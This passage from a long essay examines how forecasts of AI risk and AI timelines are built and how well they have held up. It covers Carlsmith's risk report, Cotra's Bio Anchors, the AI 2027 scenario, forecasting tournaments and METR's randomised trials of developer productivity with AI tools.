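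All of these people had a detailed argument to work from, about 27,000 words in the report itself, and they still disagreed by large factors, so depth doesn't guarantee agreement. The report may have brought them somewhat closer, but there is no way to tell because nobody recorded the reviewers' estimates before they read it. Open Philanthropy also sought reviews from various sources, which would tend to widen the spread of estimates.

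Some of the agreement may come from copying. According to the instructions in Aschenbrenner's copy of *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), reviewers were supposed to read the report before answering. Three of Aschenbrenner's six numbers are identical to Carlsmith's. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the report for the *Alignment Newsletter*, avoided this problem by choosing his numbers without looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3 per cent, then decided his number for the fourth premise was too low and raised his overall answer to about 4 per cent.

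The detail did show where people disagreed. This helps someone deciding which narrow study to fund next, but a policymaker who needs a single number still has a very wide range to choose from.

### Whether splitting the argument lowers the answer

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares objects to the structure of the calculation as well as the numbers. Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the more-than-77-per-cent estimate. He argues that people who break a prediction into many steps tend to underestimate its overall probability, an error some AI researchers call the multiple-stage fallacy.

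People are reluctant to give any single step a very high probability. Someone who cautiously gives each step 50 per cent gets an overall probability of 12.5 per cent from three steps but only 1.6 per cent from six. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. By the fifth premise, AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, so people have presumably ignored or mishandled the earlier warnings. The chance of recovery in that world should be lower than it seems to us now.

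Carlsmith had anticipated part of this objection. In an appendix, he shortened the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again gave about 5 per cent. This is a weak check, because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent. His better reply is that some predictions require many things to happen. His example is being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Splitting that prediction into steps makes the estimate more accurate.

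Soares would also write out the steps needed for humanity to survive. If survival needs three things and each has a 50 per cent chance, the risk is 87.5 per cent. The same cautious person can therefore get 1.6 or 87.5 per cent depending on which outcome they break into steps. Carlsmith answers that survival does not strictly need every item on such a list. For example, researchers might find a way to make AI safe even if it arrives early. That seems right, but then someone has to estimate the chance of surviving without each item, and multiplying the chances on the list is no longer enough.

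The reviews offer a little evidence that Soares is right about the direction of the error. The superforecasters' median probabilities for the premises multiply to 0.2 per cent, but their median overall estimate was 1 per cent. Kokotajlo's probabilities multiply to 44 per cent, but his overall estimate was 65 per cent. Part of the superforecasters' gap may be a statistical artefact, because the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products. An author can at least ask for the overall estimate separately and investigate any large difference.

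### One chain or many considerations

*Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (Karnofsky, 2014) distinguishes two ways to reach an overall answer. In sequence thinking, you break a decision into key questions, make your best guess at each and accept whatever follows. Carlsmith's calculation has this form. In cluster thinking, you look at the question from several perspectives, see what each implies, and weigh the conclusions against each other. A perspective may be a complex model or a crude comparison, such as noticing that similar plans have gone badly.

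Suppose five perspectives give risk estimates of 1, 3, 5, 6 and 10 per cent. Weighted equally, they average 5 per cent. If the middle estimate is ten times too high, correcting it to 0.5 per cent lowers the average only to 4.1 per cent. If a chain of multiplied factors gives 5 per cent and one factor is ten times too high, correcting that factor lowers the answer to 0.5 per cent.

An average is more vulnerable to an estimate that is far too high. If the last perspective wrongly put the risk at 80 per cent instead of 10, the average would rise to 19. Karnofsky's version guards against this by limiting how much an uncertain perspective can count, however extreme its conclusion.

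The same robustness makes a cluster harder to check. A critic who disproves one perspective hardly changes the answer, and the author can always say that the others carried more weight. Often the author hasn't written the weights down. The perspectives may also overlap. If a survey of experts, a conversation with colleagues and a popular essay all draw on the same argument, the author has counted it three times. *Sequence vs. cluster thinking* notes that in a chain, by contrast, readers can see the assumptions. That is how the reviewers could put in their own numbers.

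Karnofsky has noticed that people who rely on chains of reasoning often ask naive questions about unfamiliar subjects but eventually understand them more deeply. People who weigh many perspectives tend to have sensible views from the start but improve less with study. He has no measurements to support this. If he is right, the researcher with a few weeks to answer the Commission would do better to weigh several rough perspectives, while someone with two years would do better to build a chain.

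In practice, authors mix the two. Carlsmith says he "hazily" adjusted his premises for general doubts, such as his sense that very specific visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong. These adjustments probably improve his numbers, but a reader can't undo them to see what numbers the argument would give on its own.

### Why anyone tries to answer the whole question

Accurate answers to separate questions may still not tell anyone what to do, because the decision can depend on how the answers are related. Suppose one study finds a 50 per cent chance that very capable AI is more than ten years away, and another finds a 50 per cent chance that takeoff, the change from roughly human-level AI to something far more powerful, will be slow. Suppose also that a new regulator would be useful only if both are true. If the two are unrelated, the chance that both are true is 25 per cent. If a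 late arrival always means a fast takeoff, the chance is zero, and if it always means a slow one, the chance is 50 per cent.

*We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* makes this case more generally. Its author argues that timelines determine which safety research can finish in time, and that the kind of AI that arrives first affects both the speed of takeoff and which methods of oversight will work. The author estimates that hundreds of people worked on making AI safe, but fewer than 20 were mainly trying to combine such questions into one model.

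A narrow study of how timelines and takeoff are related would help with those two variables, but every further variable adds more relationships to study, and a decision may be due long before anyone finishes. A rough model of the whole can at least identify the relationships that matter most, though unreliable inputs will make its answer unreliable too. In the discussion below the essay, for example, the author first expected takeoff to last a year or two, then withdrew that estimate and gave a median of about three and a half years, with a 90 per cent range from six months to 15 years. A revision that large might make a plan based on the first estimate unsuitable.

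Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson argue that the best kind of research depends on how mature a field is. Researchers first need to know roughly what they value, then which broad strategy would achieve it, and then how to carry it out. Work at each level starts slowly, speeds up as the questions become clearer, and slows again when only the hard ones remain. They think research on existential risks is at the strategy stage, where a detailed study may turn out to be about the wrong thing. They also wrote the essay to explain why they were founding Convergence, an organisation for strategy research, so they had a stake in this conclusion.

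They add that strategy research is less likely to do direct harm, because its advice is general and people have time to correct it before acting on it. But general advice also reaches more people. A mistaken view about when AI will arrive could misdirect a whole field's funding, while a mistake in a narrow study would probably affect only one project.

### Weak feedback, false precision and misplaced deference

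The most serious objection is that researchers rarely find out whether their overall answers were right. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser says he spent hundreds of hours discussing goals with other experienced people in the field. He found very little consensus on which goals would do more good than harm, or even on whether faster AI progress raises or lowers the risk. This disagreement shows how valuable a correct answer would be, but also that all this discussion had not produced one.

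The invented policy from the discussion of waiting shows how accurate the research would have to be. Acting at once on the quick review was worth 28 units. If a study is right a share *q* of the time and its result determines whether the policy goes ahead, the policy is worth 92*q* − 32 units with the same odds and stakes. The study therefore has to be right more than 65 per cent of the time to improve on acting at once, even if it is free and instant. A trial of a questionnaire could plausibly meet that standard. Nobody can say whether a report on AI strategy would, though the record of past forecasts gives some indication.

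80,000 Hours replies that this kind of research has already had good effects. It credits speculative work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom with helping to put the welfare of AI systems on Anthropic's agenda. It also says such research has helped widen the range of AI risks people work on to include, for example, engineered pandemics. These examples show that the research was influential, which doesn't make it correct. But pointing out a neglected risk can be useful even without an accurate estimate of its probability, so the reply is a stronger defense of research that raises new questions than of research that produces a numerical estimate.

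A second complaint is that the numbers look more precise than they are. Carlsmith replies that using words instead is worse. Ben Levinstein, another of the reviewers, put the risk at 12 per cent and Kokotajlo put it at 65, and both could have called it "significant" without noticing that they disagreed. That is a good reason to write the number down, but it doesn't help when other people quote it without the range, or keep quoting 5 per cent after Carlsmith has moved to more than 10.

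People also defer to the wrong experts. Someone who studies the inner workings of language models can often test an idea within days and drop it if it fails. An audience may then ask the same person how governments will respond to dangerous AI, where a bad guess might go uncorrected for years. Good experimental work is some evidence of good strategic judgement, but the audience may treat it as much stronger evidence than it is.

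One remedy is to combine many people's views. This works best when they make different mistakes, and Carlsmith warns that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it. The superforecasters were a useful check because Good Judgment had chosen them for their forecasting records. He moved only somewhat towards their estimate because their written arguments had not persuaded him, their record on long-range questions was less proven, and he considers the sixth premise largely a matter of ethics. He accepts that good forecasters may have their greatest advantage in deciding how much each consideration should count, which is hard to argue about, so they could be right for reasons that don't appear in their reviews.

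## How overall forecasts about AI have held up

Nobody can score a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive until it does. But these forecasts depend on smaller predictions about computing power, test scores or company revenue, and many of those can now be checked. The results give some idea of what went wrong in a long report from 2020, a detailed scenario from 2025 and the pooled judgements of forecasters and experts.

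### Cotra's comparison with the brain

In 2020, Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the funder probably controlled most of the money in AI safety, so her estimate mattered well beyond it.

Cotra compared the computation needed to train such a system with the computation that developers could afford. Nobody knew the first quantity, so she made several guesses from biology and weighted them by plausibility. One guess started from the computing power of a human brain. Another, much higher, counted all the computation in animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history. For the second quantity she used "effective compute", which gives credit for better algorithms:

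effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The probability that human-level AI is affordable by a given year is the probability that it requires no more than that year's effective compute.

GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. If there is an even chance that 10³⁵ would be enough for human-level AI, the median date is when effective compute reaches a trillion times its 2020 level. That is about 2042 if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and about 2032 if it grows 10.7-fold.

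Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* lists Cotra's expected growth as 3.6 and actual growth as 10.7, based on data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra also expected growth to slow in later decades, so her median was later than 2042. Astral Codex Ten puts it at 2053, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts it at 2050. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040. A date in the 2050s now looks far too late.

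Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and on the price of computation. Her big mistake was about algorithms, which she expected to become 30 per cent more efficient each year but which became three times as efficient each year. Because the factors multiply, it is fair to divide the total error by logarithms, and algorithms then account for about three-quarters of it.

Cotra's main source was a paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68 per cent a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can aim directly at a simple benchmark but not at a system nobody has built. About a third of her error on algorithms came from that adjustment, and the rest came from the paper's own figure. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks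 than on easy ones, such as matching the 2012 system, where researchers have already made the obvious gains.

Cotra wrote in her 2020 report that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this than on any other main input. The weakest part of the report was therefore hasty, though the report as a whole was not. More time in 2020 would not have given her the later measurements, but it might have led her to use a wider range, which Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research thought the model lacked. Cotra had entered single values for inputs like this one, and the model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

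*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that the hard part was estimating how much computation human-level AI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. At the actual growth rate, though, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only about a year. Her guesses ranged over far more than a factor of ten, so the objection could still be right. Nobody can check the requirement until someone builds the system.

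Tom Davidson later extended Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up AI research. When John Crox put Epoch's growth figures into Davidson's version, the median came out at 2030. Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, takes this as a sign that the method was sound. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because 2030 matches other people's forecasts rather than something that has happened. Alexander also co-wrote a later forecast that uses some of the same ideas.

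### The growth curve in AI 2027

That later forecast, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a dated story about a leading American company that fully automates its programming and then, during 2027, reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at almost every mental task. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded it and started again.

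Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones are worth working through even when each is unlikely. The title *AI 2027* also caused some confusion. When it was published, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later because they saw a substantial chance that the technology would take much longer.

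The forecasters used a separate model to estimate when there would be a "superhuman coder", an AI that could outperform a company's best programmers and work much faster. One version of the model started from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates an AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI completes at a given success rate, such as 50 or 80 per cent. The forecasters extended the trend until the time horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder, then moved the date earlier to allow for AI speeding up its own development.

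titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the equations, the fit to past data and the code. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to that critique, says that much of it concerns the assumption of "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes a fraction *r* of the previous one, then *n* doublings take

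*d* (1 − *rⁿ*) / (1 − *r*) months.

In an invented case, the first doubling takes five months and the AI needs a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours.

| Horizon at the start | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 14 | 71 months | 39 months |
| One second | 26 | 131 months | 47 months |

With ordinary exponential growth, an AI that starts with a one-second horizon is five years behind one that starts with a one-hour horizon. With the other curve, it is eight months behind, and both reach an infinite horizon after 50 months. The choice of curve therefore affects the forecast more than the AI's current ability, which is the part that is measured.

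The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs with Lifland and others, defends the curve on theoretical grounds. It argues that AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon has to shoot upwards at some point. That is a good reason to expect a bend, but it doesn't show whether the bend will come in 2027 or 2040.

Lifland checked titotal's article for factual errors before it came out and agreed to make several changes. He and Kokotajlo also paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and that it had been reasonable to publish a model with this level of polish.

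### The revised model and the first grades

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model. With Lifland's central estimates for each input, the old one had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential. The new one predicted December 2031. The project divided the five years roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Added delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of the inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
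| Smaller speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments use | 1 year |

Most of this came from fixing the model rather than from new evidence. The authors had assumed, without noticing, that software research does not get harder as the easy discoveries run out. They had also made a programming error that exaggerated how much AI would help in the meantime.

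Lifland had partly allowed for such mistakes. The old model's full range of inputs gave a median of December 2028, but he forecast 2030 because he suspected the model had faults he hadn't found. In December 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. His rough adjustment had moved his forecast part of the way to the answer that months of repairs later produced.

Two months afterwards, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with events. They estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. Some of the results were:

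- **Programming tests.** The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rising from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025. The actual score was 74.5, about a fifth of the expected gain.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year, against a prediction of $18 billion.
- **Company value.** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025. In the scenario, leading companies reached that value in June.
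- **Time horizons.** Progress was at 104 per cent of the pace in a typical run of the original model, but only 66 per cent of the pace on the graph that the authors had published, which contained an error.

The overall grade depends on how the forecasters combine such figures. Averaging the predictions individually, instead of by category, gives 75 per cent. The forecasters graded their own predictions, but published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet. By August 2026 they put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. They also recorded a clear miss. The scenario described China merging its AI projects under state control by the middle of 2026, and that had not happened.

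### Back to 2027

The authors' forecasts have since moved back towards the original date. The milestones in this table differ. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. A superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to build, would also replace all the human researchers.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 or 2028 (model); 2030 (Lifland) |
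| December 2025 | Superhuman coder | End of 2031 (revised model) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50 per cent chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (all the authors) |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to more than a year earlier. In August, the AI Futures Project reported that three methods gave similar dates for that milestone, based respectively on time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo took the agreement as a reason for somewhat more confidence.

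Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the August model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speedup that large by November.

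The three methods were less independent than they appeared. Each was used to set the level of ability at which coding would be fully automated, but the rest of the model was the same, so a fault there would affect all three. The forecasters also chose the inputs for each method themselves, and admitted that they might have leaned towards their existing views. Combining many perspectives has this weakness when some of them share an assumption.

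The surprise may prove smaller than it looked. METR would not have been surprised by any pace from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and AI's contribution would be much less than 1.7 near the bottom of that range. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors. They suggested several reasons why the August model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion about which was correct.

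### Tournaments and expert panels

Cotra's report and AI 2027 each came from a small group with a strong interest in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute gathered a wider range of people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons and other subjects. Participants forecast alone at first, then in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could change their forecasts at each stage.

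The institute scored the questions that had come due in 2025. Four were about AI. Three asked for the best scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and the fourth asked when AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7 per cent and the AI specialists 24.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal level in the olympiad in July 2025, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was 2035 and the specialists' was 2030.

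Both groups had therefore expected much slower progress, and the superforecasters' forecasts were further off. Across all subjects, however, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. The specialists' lead on AI comes from four questions that depended on the same burst of progress, so it is closer to one result than four. That lead is a reason to give superforecasters less weight when they predict what AI will be able to do. It is less relevant to their disagreement with Carlsmith, which was mainly about whether people would regain control after a disaster.

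Other panels have made mistakes in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a survey about AI in 2025 whose respondents expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88 per cent by the end of that year, but it reached only 81 per cent. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

Expert surveys about the distant future have a more basic problem, which is that the answers depend partly on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey cited by the AI Futures Project, AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that could outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the point at which all occupations could be automated. The 69-year gap is hard to explain, since an occupation is made up of tasks. The answers also changed considerably depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year in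 which it would reach a given probability.

### Who still disagrees

The AI timelines of people who follow the field closely have become much shorter in recent months. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, expects superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said it was at least most of a decade away. Two reasons for the change were METR's report and progress in fields where a computer can check the answer.

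Two weeks later, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought Kokotajlo together with the AI researcher Ege Erdil. Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Their probabilities are closer than their dates suggest, and both men thought society needed a serious plan in either case. They should soon find out who is nearer the truth, because their forecasts for 2027 differ sharply. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on a large online store and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

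METR's findings also allow for different conclusions. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR studied how far AI can automate AI research. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence usually accept that AI research may be automated soon. They doubt that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly become superhuman at everything else, because it would need data from fields where data are slow to collect. Tadepalli also thinks extra computing power for experiments may explain some of Anthropic's faster progress. If so, that part of the speed-up would last only as long as the company could keep adding computing power.

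Another dispute is whether benchmark results apply to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. He calculates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, time horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The horizons in AI 2027 are more than 110 times as long as either. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the gap between METR's tasks and typical tasks inside AI companies at only a factor of two or three. Its author had, however, badly underestimated how much longer AI's time horizon is on easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks, expecting a factor of about four when it was about 20.

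These comparisons show that using any single time horizon for "what AI can do" is risky. They also show how AI could be speeding up research considerably where the work is easy to check, while many people see little speedup in their own jobs.

### Haste, missing considerations or a changing world

Haste explains some of the mistakes. Cotra rushed one important input, and the AI 2027 forecasters published a model with a programming error and a graph that did not match the model. But if their November forecast is right, the flawed model of April 2025 was more accurate than the more careful one that replaced it. The repairs were still justified, since research gets harder as easy discoveries run out. Presumably both models also left out something that makes progress faster, and in the first model this omission happened to offset the other mistakes. Fixing only the mistakes you can find may therefore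 make a forecast worse.

The forecasts suffered more from missing considerations than from arithmetic errors. Cotra did not know that algorithms improve faster on harder tasks, and the first AI 2027 model left out the computing power that experiments need. Spending more hours would have helped more with the AI 2027 omission than with Cotra's, since other modellers had already included computing power for experiments.

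By August 2026 the main obstacle was probably access to information. METR's staff spent three months inside Anthropic and saw evidence that outside forecasters could not have obtained by working longer on their model. Mowshowitz (2026) disagrees in *Quickly, There's No Time*, arguing that the companies had been describing their faster pace for months and that many people are now making a correction they should have made earlier. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50 per cent, and worries that some forecasters are overreacting. It is hard to say how much outsiders should have believed the companies, which have an obvious interest in reporting fast progress.

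None of this tests whether spending more time on a forecast makes it more accurate. A test would have to give similar forecasters the same question and different amounts of time, then wait for the outcome. The 2022 tournament suggests that discussion alone has limited effects. After months of reading each other's arguments, the superforecasters still gave a median 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the AI specialists gave 3 per cent.

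### Useful before it was accurate

Cotra's report was useful even though its forecast date was probably wrong. Its calculation had separate inputs, so Davidson could add the effect of AI on research and Crox could replace the growth rates without starting again. Readers could also see where to look for mistakes. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed that the result depended on a few uncertain numbers, and mentioned that the one for algorithms was weakly supported.

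Someone who used only the median would have fared worse. A funder in 2020 who planned around 2050 had 30 years and could reasonably have paid to train people who would not be senior until the 2040s. Two years later, Cotra's new median left 18 years, so projects that made sense under the first forecast might no longer finish in time.

AI 2027 was also useful because it gave figures for particular months. Within a year, comparing those figures with actual results showed that revenue was on schedule and programming scores were not. A forecast that gave only a median of 2030 could not have been checked that early. But the same detail made it easy to mistake the story for a firm prediction that everything would happen in 2027.

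Mowshowitz advises having a plan that does not depend on the date. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when nothing dramatic happens that year. This standard is hard to meet because money spent preparing for next year is not available for 2040. A funder who tries to meet it still has to decide how much to spend on each possibility, and even a poor probability estimate is better than none for that decision, provided the funder expects it to change.

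## What narrow rigorous studies of AI settle and how fast they date

Forecasters can improve their models with measurements from narrow studies, but each study answers only the question it was designed to answer. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright distinguishes methods that "clinch" a conclusion from methods that only "vouch" for it. A randomised trial can clinch a conclusion because, if the trial is run properly and the difference between groups is too large for chance, the treatment must have caused it, though this conclusion covers only the people in the trial. Expert opinion, historical comparisons and models can vouch for much broader claims, but such a claim may be false even when all the evidence for it is correct.

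Applying a trial's result elsewhere takes extra assumptions. In the invented trial of text-message reminders, the number of people who skipped their flu vaccine fell from 50 in 100 to 20. Suppose that 35 of the 50 forgot, 15 did not want the vaccine, and reminders work only on people who forget. The reminders then worked on 30 of the 35. In another town, 50 in 100 people also skip the vaccine, but only seven forget and 43 don't want it. At the same success rate, reminders would get six more people in 100 vaccinated there, instead of 30.

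To predict this, a health official has to know that forgetting is what matters, how many people in the new town forget, and that reminders work as well on them as on the forgetful people in the trial. The trial doesn't establish any of these things, so the official has to learn them some other way, and the prediction can be no more certain than those assumptions.

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

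Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of AI tools at METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon measurements, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

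Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the leading models. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes requested in code review. METR paid them $150 an hour. They finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

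The developers defined the tasks before the coin toss, so AI could not change what counted as a task. Earlier studies counted lines of code or completed pieces of work, and AI can raise both without anyone getting more done, for example by writing longer code.

The researchers measured the percentage change in time:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The estimate of *S* was 19 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 39, so the developers were slower when they could use AI. The table shows what this means for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, and what people had expected.

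| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the task | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The 19 per cent figure is adjusted. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34 per cent longer, but random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in that group, and Becker and colleagues used the developers' own forecasts to correct for this.

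They then looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they probably used it where it didn't help. They already knew their code very well. The projects were large and complicated, the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them, and its suggestions were unreliable, with developers accepting fewer than 44 per cent of them. Becker and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative, because 246 tasks are too few to test each explanation separately.

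The trial did not cover small new projects, unfamiliar code or later AI systems, and Becker and colleagues warn against extending the result to them. They also cite an experiment in which AI made developers 56 per cent faster at building a very basic web server. The results are compatible, because many people have written such servers and the AI had probably seen plenty of examples in training. A manager at a start-up would face the same problem as the health official. To use the 19 per cent figure, the manager would need to know how much of the slowdown came from working on old, familiar code, and the trial was too small to show this.

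### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the original developers 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and the new developers 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025, but described its data as only very weak evidence of how much more.

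Measurement had become harder mainly because developers had come to rely on AI tools. More of them refused to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves, though the cut from $150 an hour probably put some people off as well. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent told METR that they were keeping some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

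Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10 per cent of the time on seven of them and 60 per cent on the other three, an average of 25 per cent. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the researchers measure only 10 per cent. For this reason, METR thinks its estimates of the speed-up are probably lower bounds. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, tries to adjust for the missing tasks and developers and estimates a speed-up of about 20 per cent. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large effect, so the figure is a rough guide to how much the missing data could matter.

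Even the time a task took had become harder to measure, because some developers set an AI agent to work and did something unrelated while they waited. Others chose different kinds of task because AI was good at them. In a May survey, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and about value, meaning how useful the resulting work is to a person's team. Someone who uses AI to finish ten minor jobs that were not worth doing before has become much faster but may have added little value.

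Every remedy METR considered has a drawback. If researchers set the tasks, developers can't hold any back, but the work is less realistic. If researchers assign each developer to use AI for everything or nothing, the choice of tasks matters less, but even more people may refuse to join, and the trial needs more participants to detect the same effect.

Readers soon dropped these qualifications and misread the study despite its narrow question. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complains of posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18 per cent productivity boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, makes the opposite mistake by describing the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged, although it had gone from a 19 per cent slowdown to an 18 per cent speed-up.

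### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR's later estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before doesn't contradict the 2025 trial, because the trial measured how long individual developers took to complete a task, not how quickly a whole company's models improve.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team conducted about 15 interviews at the company and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests on one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

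That interval accounts for chance but not for the analysts' choices. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The figure also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that data from the public models alone could show a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Including the unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend.

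METR also had to estimate how much of the faster progress was due to AI, and tentatively put it at about 80 per cent. A trial could not settle this, because there is no second Anthropic working without AI to compare with. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but thought that other factors had contributed in late 2025. A new kind of model, for example, can speed up progress even if people did all the research behind it. Epoch AI fitted several curves to past results and checked which best predicted data it had held back. It found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because developers had introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

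Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Outsiders can download the data from the 2025 trial and recalculate the 19 per cent figure, but they have to trust METR's judgement for the 80 per cent figure. In Cartwright's terms, METR clinched a small claim about 16 developers but can only vouch for a much more important claim about Anthropic.

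Estimating the researchers' speed from the company's pace requires further assumptions, which Cotra (2026) sets out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra now works at METR but was not involved in the assessment.) Progress comes from computing power and better algorithms. If each supplied half of the old pace and computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three.

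Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that their work and the computing power for experiments matter equally, in a standard economic formula:

rate of discovery = √(researchers' work × computing power for experiments)

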